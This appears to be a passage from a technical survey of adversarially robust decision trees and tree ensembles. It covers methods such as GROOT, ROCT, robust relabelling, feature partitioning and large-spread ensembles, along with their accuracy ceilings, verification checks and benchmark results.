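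On the fifteen data sets that both methods completed, the averages for PRAdaBoost and provable boosting differed by only about one percentage point. Provable boosting produced no result within 12 hours on the photographs, which have 3,072 features. On the other data sets, PRAdaBoost trained about ten times faster. Boosting raised FPRDT's average by only 1.2 points, to 79.2%, although it helped much more on the handwritten digits.

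The paper's tally of wins looks more decisive than these figures because it counts a competing method's unfinished runs as wins. FPRDT has 16 wins, one tie and one loss against TREANT, but TREANT finished on only five data sets, where FPRDT won three times, tied once and lost once. PRAdaBoost's nine wins, seven ties and two losses against provable boosting include three wins on the photographs. The significance tests behind these tallies also treat the 25 runs per data set as independent, although their training data overlap.

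Tree depth may explain part of FPRDT's lead over GROOT. Guo and colleagues let GROOT trees grow without a depth limit, whereas Vos and Verwer had limited single trees to depth 4. FPRDT stops when no split lowers the robust error, but GROOT keeps splitting and can add leaves that an attacker can exploit. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer acknowledge that greedy robust learners do relatively worse on deep trees, and they improve such trees and forests by changing the leaves' predictions after training. A comparison with tuned depth would show how much of the lead comes from how FPRDT chooses splits.

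## Optimal robust trees and the best accuracy attainable, 2020 to 2022

GROOT, TREANT and FPRDT are greedy, so none guarantees a near-optimal tree. To find out how far greedy methods fall short of the optimum, *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) introduced ROCT, which optimizes all the splits and leaves of a tree together. The paper also showed how to calculate an upper bound on the adversarial accuracy that any model, tree or not, can reach on a given set of points.

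Greedy learning can fail on a small artificial data set with two features and four clusters of points. One cluster lies near each corner of a square, and diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same class. A split through the middle leaves both classes equally common on each side, so it scores no better than no split, and a greedy learner has no basis for choosing its first split. GROOT and TREANT did no better than random guessing on this kind of data. A tree of depth 2 can classify every point correctly by splitting on one feature at the root and on the other in both branches. ROCT finds this tree because it does not require the first split to be useful by itself.

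### From two nested problems to one

Training for the worst case normally puts one optimization inside another, because the learner has to find the strongest attack on every training point before it can compare trees. ROCT avoids the inner search by minimizing the adversarial 0-1 loss, the same count of errors that FPRDT uses. All changes that take a point to the same leaf produce the same prediction, so the learner only has to know which leaves the attacker can reach. A single minimization remains:

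minimize over trees T: Σ_i [some leaf within reach of point i predicts a class other than y_i]

FPRDT reduces this sum one split at a time. With ROCT, a general-purpose solver minimizes the whole sum at once, for trees up to a fixed depth. The solver chooses values for these variables:

- for each decision node, the feature to test and the threshold
- for each leaf, the class it predicts
- for each training point and decision node, one 0/1 variable for whether the attacker can send the point left and another for whether the attacker can send it right
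- for each training point, a 0/1 variable that marks an error.

If a point's value minus the largest allowed decrease is at or below the threshold, its "left" variable must be 1. If the value plus the largest allowed increase is above the threshold, its "right" variable must be 1. Near the threshold, both are 1. If the variables along a complete path to a leaf that predicts the wrong class are all 1, the point's error variable must be 1 too. The solver minimizes the sum of the error variables.

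Suppose there are three training points: a benign one at (0.2, 0.2) and two malicious ones at (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3). With an ε of 0.2, a tree that splits the first feature at 0.5 always sends the benign point left and the last point right. The middle point's first feature can take any value from 0.3 to 0.7, so both of its variables are 1. The left leaf predicts "benign", so this point counts as an error. No tree with a single split avoids an error, but a tree of depth 2 does. It first splits the second feature at 0.55, which isolates the middle point, and then splits the first feature at 0.5 to separate the other two.

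Vos and Verwer wrote the problem both as a MILP and as a maximum satisfiability problem (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every logical statement in one set and as many as possible in a second set. Here, the second set contains the statement "point i is not an error" for each point i. MaxSAT has no continuous variables, so this version uses a 0/1 variable for each possible threshold value. For a tree of depth d, n points and p features, the number of constraints grows in proportion to 2^d·n·p, or to 2^d·n for a MILP with continuous thresholds. In either case, the solving time can grow exponentially with problem size.

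### How close greedy learners come

The researchers compared the methods on eight data sets with 277 to 6,497 points and 3 to 37 features, using three values of ε for each. They gave each method 30 minutes on one processor core and chose its tree depth by cross-validation. The best version of ROCT was a MILP whose solver started from GROOT's tree and searched for a better one. The table gives adversarial accuracy on test data, in percent, for the middle value of ε. "Constant answer" is the share of the more common class in the whole data set.

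| Data | ε | Constant answer | Ordinary tree | GROOT | ROCT, MaxSAT | ROCT, MILP started from GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.09 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 68.4 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Blood donors | 0.02 | 76.2 | 64.7 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Breast cancer | 0.39 | 65.0 | 7.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Printing faults (cylinder-bands) | 0.28 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.07 | 65.1 | 36.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
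| Survival after surgery | 0.03 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Radar readings (ionosphere) | 0.28 | 64.1 | 16.9 | 84.5 | 81.7 | 84.5 |
| Wine | 0.03 | 63.3 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 66.2 |

Over all 24 combinations of data set and ε, the MILP started from GROOT's tree averaged 73.5% adversarial accuracy, compared with 72.6% for GROOT and 38.8% for ordinary trees. The MaxSAT version, which did not need GROOT's tree, averaged 72.9%. TREANT averaged 69.2%, partly because it often ran out of time and was replaced by a constant prediction. The MILP beat GROOT in six combinations, lost in three and tied in 15. Each data set had only one train-test split, and some test sets were so small that the difference of 10.7 percentage points on printing faults amounts to six inputs out of 56.

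Vos and Verwer compared GROOT's trees with the MaxSAT solver's on training data, which measures only how well each method optimizes. They gave the solver two hours per tree and tested depths of 1 to 5. Most of GROOT's trees reached at least 95% of the solver's adversarial accuracy, and all but one reached at least 92%, with the exception at about 87%. The solver could prove that its tree was the best possible only up to depth 2 for most data sets and depth 4 for some. Better trees may exist at greater depths, so GROOT's true shortfall may be larger than measured.

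The method therefore suits small problems, with up to a few thousand points and tens of features. Dynamic programming has made optimal ordinary trees much faster to find, but Vos notes that it does not apply directly to robust trees. Without an attacker, each point goes to one side of a split, so a learner can optimize the two sides separately. An attacker may be able to send a point to either side, and the point counts as one error if either side misclassifies it, so the best subtree on the left depends on the one on the right.

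### A ceiling for every model

Opposite-class points that an attacker can turn into the same input limit the best attainable robust accuracy, just as they limit PRAdaBoost. Under L∞, two points of opposite classes conflict in this way when they differ by at most 2ε in every feature. If only malicious points can move, the threshold is ε, because the malicious point has to reach the benign one.

To count the unavoidable errors, Vos and Verwer link every such pair. One point may have many links, so counting links would overstate the errors. They instead look for a maximum matching, the largest possible set of links in which no point appears twice. Each matched pair costs at least one error, and different pairs cost different errors. With n points and M matched pairs,

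adversarial accuracy ≤ (n − M)/n

This example has one feature and an ε of 0.1, so points of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 0.2 apart:

| Point | Class | Value | Values within reach | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 | D |
| B | benign | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | D |
| C | benign | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | E, F |
| D | malicious | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | A, B |
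| E | malicious | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | C |
| F | malicious | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | C |

All four links involve C or D, so a matching can contain at most two of them, such as A–D and C–E. The highest possible adversarial accuracy is therefore (6 − 2)/6, or 66.7%. A single split at 0.40 reaches it by classifying A, B, E and F correctly under every allowed change. An ordinary tree with thresholds at 0.225, 0.675 and 0.775 is 100% accurate without an attack, but only A is safe from the attacker, so its adversarial accuracy is 16.7%.

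Some model can always reach the ceiling on the points used to compute it. By König's theorem, if there are two classes, deleting as many points as there are matched pairs is enough to remove all conflicts, provided the right points are chosen. Here, deleting C and D is enough. The allowed regions of the remaining points then don't overlap with those of the opposite class, so a sufficiently flexible model can classify all the remaining points correctly. A small tree may not be flexible enough, although optimal trees of depth 1 or 2 came close to the ceiling on some of the eight data sets.

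The ceiling also helps in choosing ε. At an ε of 0.1, no model can beat a constant answer on the blood donor data, while the same ε does not lower the ceiling on the printing data. Vos and Verwer therefore chose values of ε that put the ceiling a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from 100% down to the accuracy of a constant answer. In 2025, Vos wrote that many early comparisons had used values so small or so large that they hid real differences between methods. *Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret* (2023) also warns that a large perturbation range can make good and bad models score alike. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* instead picks the ε at which attacks succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary forest classifies correctly, so the value depends on the weaknesses of that forest rather than on what a better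 model could achieve.

The conflicts can also speed up ROCT. Adding a constraint for each conflicting pair that at least one of the two points must be an error keeps the solver from searching for trees that cannot exist.

### Removing conflicting points before training

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) had already used the same graph to clean training data. Its method, adversarial pruning, deletes the fewest points needed to keep opposite classes at least 2r apart, where r is the perturbation size the model should withstand. Any ordinary learner can then train on the rest. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm quickly finds the smallest set of deletions. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

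The deletions approximate an ideal classifier based on the true distribution of the data. This classifier assigns each class a region, with the regions 2r apart and placed to contain as many correctly labelled inputs as possible. Yang and colleagues proved that no classifier has a higher adversarial accuracy. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved that, with enough data, nearest-neighbour classifiers and some related methods approach this ideal when trained after the deletions.

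Yang and colleagues tested pruning with an r of 0.3 on nine two-class data sets. They divided the average distance needed to evade each robust model by the average distance needed to evade an ordinary one. For single trees, where the distances are exact, pruning gave ratios from 1.19 to 4.51. It did better than the worst-case splits of Chen and colleagues on six of the nine, but much worse on handwritten 1s and 7s, with a ratio of 1.32 compared with 3.97. For forests, where they measured the distances with a heuristic attack, pruning did better on seven.

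These factors do not account for accuracy, and an r of 0.3 is very large for some of the datasets. On the diabetes dataset, an ε of 0.09 already lowers the best attainable accuracy three quarters of the way to that of always predicting the same class.

Pruning also leaves the learner unchanged. Suppose a benign and a malicious point differ by 0.50 in one feature and by 0.02 in another. They are far enough apart that pruning with an r of 0.1 keeps both. An ordinary learner may still separate them on the second feature, because both splits score equally well, and an attacker can then easily move the malicious point across the threshold.

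### Relabelling the leaves of a finished tree

Vos and Verwer used matching again in 2022 to repair trees after training. Their method, robust relabelling, keeps all the splits and changes only the classes that the leaves predict. It works as follows:

1. For each training point, it finds all the leaves that an attacker could send the point to.
2. It links two points of opposite classes if they can reach the same leaf, because that leaf must be wrong for one of them.
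3. It finds a maximum matching and uses it to identify the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no links.
4. It ignores these points and gives each leaf the class of the remaining points that can reach it.

No leaf can now receive remaining points of both classes, so step 4 never runs into a contradiction and all the remaining points are safe. Because the method removed as few points as possible, no other labelling of the same leaves has a higher adversarial accuracy on the training data. A tree with 32 leaves has more than four billion labellings, but the method does not try them one by one. With n points, m features and L leaves, it takes at most on the order of n·m·L + n²·L + n^2.5 operations. The proof does not depend on how the attacker may change the points, so the method also works for distances other than L∞.

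In the six-point example, the ordinary tree has a leaf for values between 0.225 and 0.675. B and E can both reach it, although no value is within reach of both. C and D can also both reach it, so the graph has six links instead of four. The largest matching now has three pairs (A–D, B–E and C–F), so the best labelling gets three of the six points right, compared with one under the original labels. Of the tree's original five errors, two were unavoidable for any model, one came from where the learner had put the thresholds, and two came from the labels.

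Vos and Verwer tested relabelling on ten data sets of 195 to 6,497 points, using exact attacks with ε from 0.005 to 0.1. Single and boosted trees had a maximum depth of 5, and each ensemble had 100 trees. The table gives averages over the ten data sets, in percent. The paper reports accuracy without an attack only for the ordinary models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after relabelling | Adversarial accuracy before | Adversarial accuracy after relabelling |
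|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 84.5 | 81.7 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 86.3 | 80.5 | 55.7 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary forest | 88.8 | 81.4 | 61.2 | 76.0 |
| GROOT tree | – | – | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| GROOT forest | – | – | 73.7 | 79.9 |

A relabelled ordinary forest was on average slightly more robust than a GROOT forest without relabelling, and combining the two methods worked best. The labelling is guaranteed to be optimal only for single trees, because the best labels for each tree in an ensemble may not be the best for their combined vote.

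Some of the gains are less useful than they look. On a dataset that classifies chemicals by whether they biodegrade, relabelling raised the ordinary forest's adversarial accuracy from 17.3% to 66.3%, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 86.8% to 66.3%. The more common class makes up 66.3% of the data, so the forest apparently gave every input the same answer. On the wine data, the relabelled forest's accuracy was only 49.8%, whereas always predicting the more common class would give 63%.

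When both used ordinary learners, relabelling also had higher adversarial accuracy than pruning in 28 of 30 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. At these values of ε, pruning often deleted only a few points, so the resulting models were almost as easy to evade as ordinary ones.

One can also score each candidate split by the size of the matching while the tree grows. The resulting trees were about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees, but training on 2,000 points took more than an hour.

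### When separated classes allow small trees

If no points of opposite classes conflict, the best attainable accuracy is 100%, but reaching it may take a very large tree. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) give an upper bound on the depth needed. They scale each of d features to the range from −1 to 1 and assume that opposite classes are at least 2r apart under L∞. A tree can then cut every feature into intervals about r wide. Points in the same cell are too close together to belong to different classes, so the tree makes no training errors. Its depth is at most 6d/r, regardless of the number of training points.

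A tree of that depth can have exponentially many leaves, and on some data no small tree is accurate. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove this with a larger version of the four-cluster data. Every corner of a d-dimensional cube is a point, and its class depends on whether an even or odd number of its features are positive. Opposite classes are as far apart as the range allows, but a tree whose accuracy beats guessing by γ must still have a size of at least γ·2^d. With 20 features, a tree needs more than 100,000 nodes to reach 60% accuracy.

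Small models are possible under the stronger condition that a weighted sum of the features separates the classes with a margin. Suppose the weights w_j are non-negative and add up to 1, and the sum Σ w_j·x_j is at least γ for every malicious point and at most −γ for every benign one. Then, for any weighting of the training points, some single test of the form "feature j is at least θ" correctly classifies at least about ½ + γ/2 of the total weight. If feature j is chosen with probability w_j and θ is chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1, a malicious point passes the test with probability ½ + ½Σ w_j·x_j, which is at least ½ + γ/2. A benign point fails it with at least that probability too. At least one test must do as well as the average over these random choices.

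Boosting can combine such tests into a risk score, which counts how many conditions an input meets and predicts "malicious" if it meets at least half. The number of conditions needed grows with 1/γ² but not with the number of features. Raising a feature never lowers the score, so the attacker's best move against a malicious point is to lower every feature as far as possible. The learner therefore lowers all features of the malicious training points by τ and raises those of the benign ones by τ. A model that classifies a shifted point correctly also classifies the original correctly after any change of up to τ. If τ is γ/2, the shifted classes still have a margin of γ/2.

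On thirteen real data sets, the method used few conditions and usually made evasion at least as hard as the other methods did, but it was sometimes much less accurate. For spam email, it used 5.6 conditions on average, whereas the robust trees of Chen and colleagues used 72.3 splits. Evading it took an average distance of 0.05, compared with 0.04 for their trees. Its accuracy was 79% compared with 87% on spam email, and 77% compared with 96% on car evaluations.

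The theory does not explain these results well, because the margins in the data were tiny. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove some points to make most of the data sets linearly separable. Even then, the margin was 0.001 or less on seven of the thirteen data sets and only 0.000002 on spam email. A margin γ of 0.001 guarantees robustness only to changes of 0.0005, and makes 1/γ² a million.

### Unavoidable losses and avoidable ones

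Whether robustness must reduce accuracy on unaltered data depends on how close the conflicting points are. If two conflicting points are at most ε apart, a model that is robust on one must misclassify the other even without an attack. This applies to B and D and to C and E in the six-point example, so every model that reaches the 66.7% ceiling under attack also has 66.7% accuracy on unaltered data. If the points are between ε and 2ε apart, a flexible enough model can classify both correctly without an attack and misclassify only one under attack.

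Low accuracy under attack is due to the learner if another method does better on the same data at the same ε. On the biodegradation data, relabelling the ordinary forest gave 66.3% accuracy under attack, no better than always predicting the same class, but relabelling the GROOT forest gave 78.1%. The ordinary forest was therefore limited by its splits rather than by the data.

A learner can score below the ceiling partly because the task is hard. On diabetes with an ε of 0.05, the ceiling is about 91%, but GROOT and both versions of ROCT scored 64.9%, the same as predicting one class for every case. Provable boosting had done no better at this ε. The ceiling assumes a model that can fit every point individually, including those whose class the features do not predict. Even without an attack, ordinary models classify only about 77% of new diabetes cases correctly, so the difficulty of the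 task explains part of the gap.

A larger sample from the same source also usually has a lower ceiling, because it contains more close pairs. A small sample with many features may have no conflicts, even if many would appear with more data.

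## Ensembles trained so that their robustness can be checked, 2020 to 2025

Measuring how far a robust ensemble falls short of the best attainable accuracy requires an exact check, which can take exponential time even after robust training. Researchers at Ca' Foscari University of Venice therefore restricted the ensembles their learners produce so that every one can be checked quickly. Ensembles of stumps could already be checked quickly under L∞. The newer methods allow deeper trees but limit how the trees share features.

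### Separate features for separate trees

In an L0 attack, the attacker can change any b features by any amount. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021), in *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios*, randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 groups of about equal size and train one tree on each group. Changing b features affects at most b trees, so at least b + 1 trees, a majority, vote as before.

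With b = 1, there are three groups and three trees. If all three trees classify a malicious email correctly, an attacker who changes one feature can change only one vote, and "malicious" still wins two to one. But if one tree is already wrong, the attacker needs to change only one of the two correct votes to evade detection. The method therefore limits how many votes an attacker can change but does not guarantee the right answer.

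To improve accuracy, the learner repeats the process for r rounds with new random groups, and all r(2b + 1) trees vote. It keeps a round only if that round's trees together beat a constant answer on the training data. Each feature belongs to one group per round, so the attacker can change at most r·b votes. An input is guaranteed safe if fewer than r/2 trees misclassify it before the attack. With b = 1 and 100 rounds, the guarantee requires more than 250 of the 300 trees to be right, although each is trained on only a third of the features.

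This limit is often too pessimistic, because a tree's vote can change only if the tree tests an altered feature on the input's path. For each feature, Calzavara and colleagues count the correct trees that could change if the attacker raised it, and do a separate count for lowering it. A fast bound adds up the b largest counts, using one direction per feature. Suppose nine trees vote and one is already wrong, so the attacker needs four more. If three correct trees test feature A and two test feature B, the fast bound is five, which cannot rule out a successful attack on both features. A slower bound counts each tree only once. If both trees that test B also test A, the attacker can affect only three trees, and the input is safe. A brute-force search handles the inputs that neither bound can certify.

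The table gives exact adversarial accuracy in percent. The random-subset method trains each tree on a random sample of the features, and these samples can overlap. The wine and breast cancer results come from the 2021 paper. The spam results use nine groups and come from the first version of that paper, which Calzavara and colleagues posted in 2020.

| Data | Constant answer | Features altered | Ordinary forest | Random subsets | Feature partitioning |
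|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 60.6 | 0 | 96 | 90 | 88 |
| | | 1 | 58 | 82 | 83 |
| | | 2 | 18 | 70 | 77 |
| Wine | 73.0 | 1 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| | | 2 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 75.0 |
| | | 3 | 0.0 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Breast cancer | 62.7 | 1 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| | | 2 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 |
| | | 3 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 81.6 |

Partitioning helped most against attacks on two or three features. It needs many informative features, and the wine data have only 13. The wine models for the two stronger attacks used 11 groups, so each tree used only one or two features. Against three altered features, the wine model did worse than always giving the same answer. The wine test set has only about 36 inputs, so a difference of 2.8 percentage points corresponds to one wine.

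The bounds were close to the exact values when training assumed a strong enough attacker. On the breast cancer dataset, with an attacker who could alter two features, a forest trained for b = 3 had an exact adversarial accuracy of 90.0% and a fast bound of 87.6%. A forest trained for b = 1 had an exact accuracy of 67.0%, but both bounds were zero. Altering two features can affect up to two thirds of that forest's trees, so counting the affected trees cannot certify any prediction.

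### Gaps between thresholds

Feature partitioning keeps trees in the same round from sharing a useful feature, which is stricter than necessary against an attacker who can change a feature only slightly. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) introduces large-spread ensembles, in which trees can share a feature as long as its thresholds in different trees lie more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree may be closer together.

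Suppose ε is 2, and three trees test the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. For an input with the value 11, the attacker can fool the first tree by lowering the value to 10 or the second by raising it above 12, but no single value does both. Checking each tree separately would find two of the three vulnerable, even though no attack can change the majority vote. The trees with thresholds at 12 and 17 cannot both be vulnerable on the same input, because the thresholds are 5 apart and the attacker's range is only 4 wide.

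In a large-spread ensemble, an attacker can therefore use each feature against only one tree. Changes that fool different trees involve different features, and the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. This leads to a simple check for a majority vote among m trees, where m is odd:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change within ε that leads to a wrong leaf. A tree that is already wrong needs no change.
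2. The attacker needs (m + 1)/2 wrong votes. If fewer trees than that are vulnerable, the input is safe.
3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 smallest changes and compute the size of their combination. This is the largest of them under L∞, their sum under L1, and the square root of the sum of their squares under L2. The input is safe if the result is greater than ε.

Suppose ε is 0.10 and fooling each of three trees takes a change of 0.06, 0.07 or 0.09, each to a different feature. The attacker must fool two trees, and the two smallest changes are 0.06 and 0.07. Their combined size is 0.07 under L∞ and 0.092 under L2, so the attack succeeds under both distances. Under L1 it is 0.13, which exceeds ε, so the input is safe. Calzavara and colleagues prove that the check is exact for all three distances. For m trees with N nodes in total, it takes on the order of N + m log m operations.

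Under L0, the attacker can move a feature any distance, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough and the trees cannot share features. Under L∞ they can, but the number of trees that can share a feature falls quickly as ε grows. If the feature is scaled to between 0 and 1, about 33 trees can have a threshold on it when ε is 0.015, but only five when ε is 0.1 and two when it is 0.3. The method therefore suits small perturbations. In the tests on handwritten 2s and 6s, the largest ε was 0.015, a twentieth of what Andriushchenko and Hein used for the same digits.

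### Moving thresholds apart

The obvious way to obtain a large-spread ensemble is to train a large forest and keep only trees that are compatible. Finding a compatible subset of a given size is NP-hard. In preliminary tests, it was also hopeless in practice, because any two trees from an ordinary forest already broke the rule. They tended to use the same important features at nearly the same thresholds. The learner therefore moves thresholds as well:

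1. It trains an ordinary random forest with several times as many trees as it needs and picks one tree at random.
2. It adds the tree that has the fewest features in conflict with those already chosen.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, it lowers the smaller one and raises the larger one by a random amount. This can create new conflicts, so it repeats the step up to a fixed number of times.
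4. If conflicts remain, it discards the new tree. It then returns to step 2 until it has enough trees.

For larger ensembles, the learner first divides the features into groups, builds a smaller large-spread ensemble on each group, and merges the results.

The next table shows the results for 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest ε tested on each data set. All figures except ε are percentages. A range means that Silva, the verifier for ordinary forests, ran out of time on some inputs.

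| Data | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary | Adversarial accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The learner does not account for attacks when choosing splits, so the gain in robustness is a side effect of the wider gaps. The gain was large on the images. Accuracy fell most on the two security data sets. On malware, the error rate rose from 2% to 12%, and even at the smallest ε it was 11%. On web spam, accuracy fell by nine percentage points, while adversarial accuracy rose by one. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread malware models relied less on a few numerical features that were important to the ordinary forest and more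 on categorical features, whose values lie further apart.

The gain in checking time was clearer. The new check covered all 4,200 test images of 2s and 6s in 129 seconds and used 0.03 GB of memory. Silva ran for four hours on the ordinary forest, with a limit of one minute per image, and left 190 images undecided. With a ten-minute limit, 166 were still undecided. Training took at most 137 seconds on three of the data sets but about half an hour on web spam, where many values lie close to zero and the thresholds were hard to separate.

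### Boosted ensembles

All trees count equally in a majority vote, so the attacker starts with the ones whose predictions are easiest to change. In a boosted ensemble, a small change to the input may lower the margin only slightly, while a larger one lowers it a lot. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) worked out how much of the earlier result still holds for boosted ensembles in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*.

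Under L∞, the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. An attack would do the most damage by sending the input to the worst reachable leaf of every tree. For ordinary ensembles, adding up the values of these leaves gives only Andriushchenko and Hein's bound, because there may be no single input that reaches them all. The gap rule guarantees that such an input exists, so for large-spread ensembles the sum is the exact worst case, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of nodes. If ε is larger than the learner assumed, the sum is again only a bound.

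Under L0, L1, L2 and the distances in between, checking robustness remains NP-hard. This is expected for L1 and L2 because the stumps in Wang and colleagues' hardness proof each use a different feature and so already satisfy the gap rule. The L0 proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Each number s becomes a tree that tests s features in a row and adds s to the output only if the attacker changes all of them. The attacker may change at most as many features as the target number, and the output must reach the target to flip the prediction. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the attacker can reach a target of 11 by changing the features of the first and third trees, but no attack can reach a target of 12.

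In practice, the attacker's L0 budget is small, and a table makes the search fast. The check goes through the trees one by one and records the largest drop in the margin for each number of altered features. Suppose changing one feature of tree A lowers the margin by 0.3, changing two features of A lowers it by 0.8, and changing one feature of tree B lowers it by 0.4. An attacker who can change two features does better by changing both in A, which lowers the margin by 0.8, than by changing one in each tree, which lowers it by 0.7. For L1 and L2, the check first converts distances to whole numbers, rounding in the attacker's favour where necessary, as Wang and colleagues' check does.

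Training is simpler than for forests. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot split the same feature at a threshold that would break the gap rule. Each new tree can correct errors that the restriction caused in earlier ones. If too few thresholds remain, training stops early.

They compared these models with ordinary boosted trees, tuning both for accuracy. The table gives percentages for the strongest attack under each distance.

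| Data | Attack | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary | Adversarial accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | L∞, 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 47–89 | 88 |
| | L0, 3 features | 97 | 96 | 86 | 85 |
| | L1, 0.15 | 97 | 96 | 72 | 66 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | L∞, 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 75–95 | 97 |
| | L0, 3 features | 99 | 99 | 23–65 | 96 |
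| | L1, 0.15 | 99 | 99 | 80–88 | 84 |
| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | 99 | 99 | 61–97 | 96 |
| | L0, 3 features | 99 | 96 | unknown | 79 |
| | L1, 0.004 | 99 | 96 | unknown | 89 |

Under L∞, the restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy, even on web spam, where the forests had lost nine points. The benefit to robustness is harder to judge because the ranges for ordinary models are so wide. The large-spread model is certain to be more robust only on the 2s and 6s under L∞ and L0. It was less robust on T-shirts and dresses under L1, which the researchers attribute to its smaller size. They suggest choosing models by adversarial accuracy instead, since the check is now fast enough to run on every candidate.

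On 500 web spam inputs, the L∞ check took 4 seconds, compared with 2,142 seconds for Silva on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Silva was faster on the 2s and 6s at the smallest ε, taking 1 second compared with 13 for the new check.

### Evolving small trees with an exact check

Where a single tree is accurate enough, there are no interactions between trees to restrict, and the check is cheap enough to use during training. Ranzato and Zanella (2021), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, who also developed Silva, used it to breed robust trees. Ranzato and Zanella first posted the method in December 2020. It gives each candidate tree the score

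0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × stability

where stability is the share of training points whose prediction no allowed change can alter, whether the prediction is right or wrong. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth nine points of stability. When stability was the only criterion, the method always returned a constant answer.

Silva computes stability by abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that follows a whole set of inputs through a program at once. Here the set is the box of all inputs within L∞ distance ε of a training point. At each split, Silva sends the box left or right, or cuts it in two if the threshold passes through it. The point is stable if every leaf reached predicts the same class. The result is exact because cutting a box at a threshold produces two smaller boxes, so no approximation is needed.

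The method starts with a population of trees that each consist of a single leaf, and it produces each new generation as follows:

1. It carries over the tree with the highest score.
2. It picks two parents at random, favouring high scores, and replaces a random branch of one with a random branch of the other. It then removes any parts that no input can reach.
3. It sometimes also mutates the new tree by turning a leaf into a split or cutting off a branch. To choose a new split, it scores the whole tree with each candidate in place.
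4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the new generation is complete.

The method ran for 100 generations on most data sets and 500 on diabetes.

The next table compares the evolved models with Andriushchenko and Hein's provable boosting. The evolved model is a single tree in every row except the last, where it is a forest of 50 trees. Accuracies are in percent.

| Data | Accuracy, evolved | Accuracy, provable | Adversarial accuracy, evolved | Adversarial accuracy, provable | Leaves, evolved | Leaves, provable |
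|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100.0 | 99.3 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 4 | 80 |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.3 | 78.7 | 85 | 913 |
| Diabetes | 76.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 64.3 | 83 | 79 |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 97.9 | 99.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 | 30 | 3,258 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 98.1 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 76 | 3,777 |
| Clothing images, ten classes | 86.4 | 85.8 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 119,986 | 97,279 |

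Provable boosting was more robust on five of the six data sets, but several of the evolved trees are small enough to read. On the sixth, cod-rna, a single evolved tree with 85 leaves was more accurate and much more robust than an ensemble with 913 leaves, on more than 270,000 test inputs. The forest did badly on the clothing images, possibly because the method scores each tree separately and never checks the combined vote.

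Results also depend on the random seed. When Ranzato and Zanella repeated the training 1,000 times with different seeds, accuracy and stability mostly stayed within five percentage points of the median. But on a set of radar readings, a quarter of the trees had stability below 30%, and only half reached 65%. The 84.4% stability they report for this data set therefore comes from a better run than is typical.

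### Glitches between test inputs

Even an exact check covers only inputs near the ones it starts from. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of error, called a glitch, that can occur anywhere in the input space. A glitch consists of three nearby inputs that differ in a single feature, where the model gives the middle one a different answer from the other two. For example, an admissions model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

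Adversarial accuracy does not separate such errors from ordinary class boundaries. Chandra and colleagues found robustness failures around 258 of 2,200 test inputs in a published boosted model for detecting engine misfires, all of which count equally as errors under attack. In 35 cases, training points of both classes lay within the same small region, so the prediction could be expected to change there. In 137 cases, all the nearby training points belonged to one class, which suggests a real defect. The other 86 had too few training points nearby to tell.

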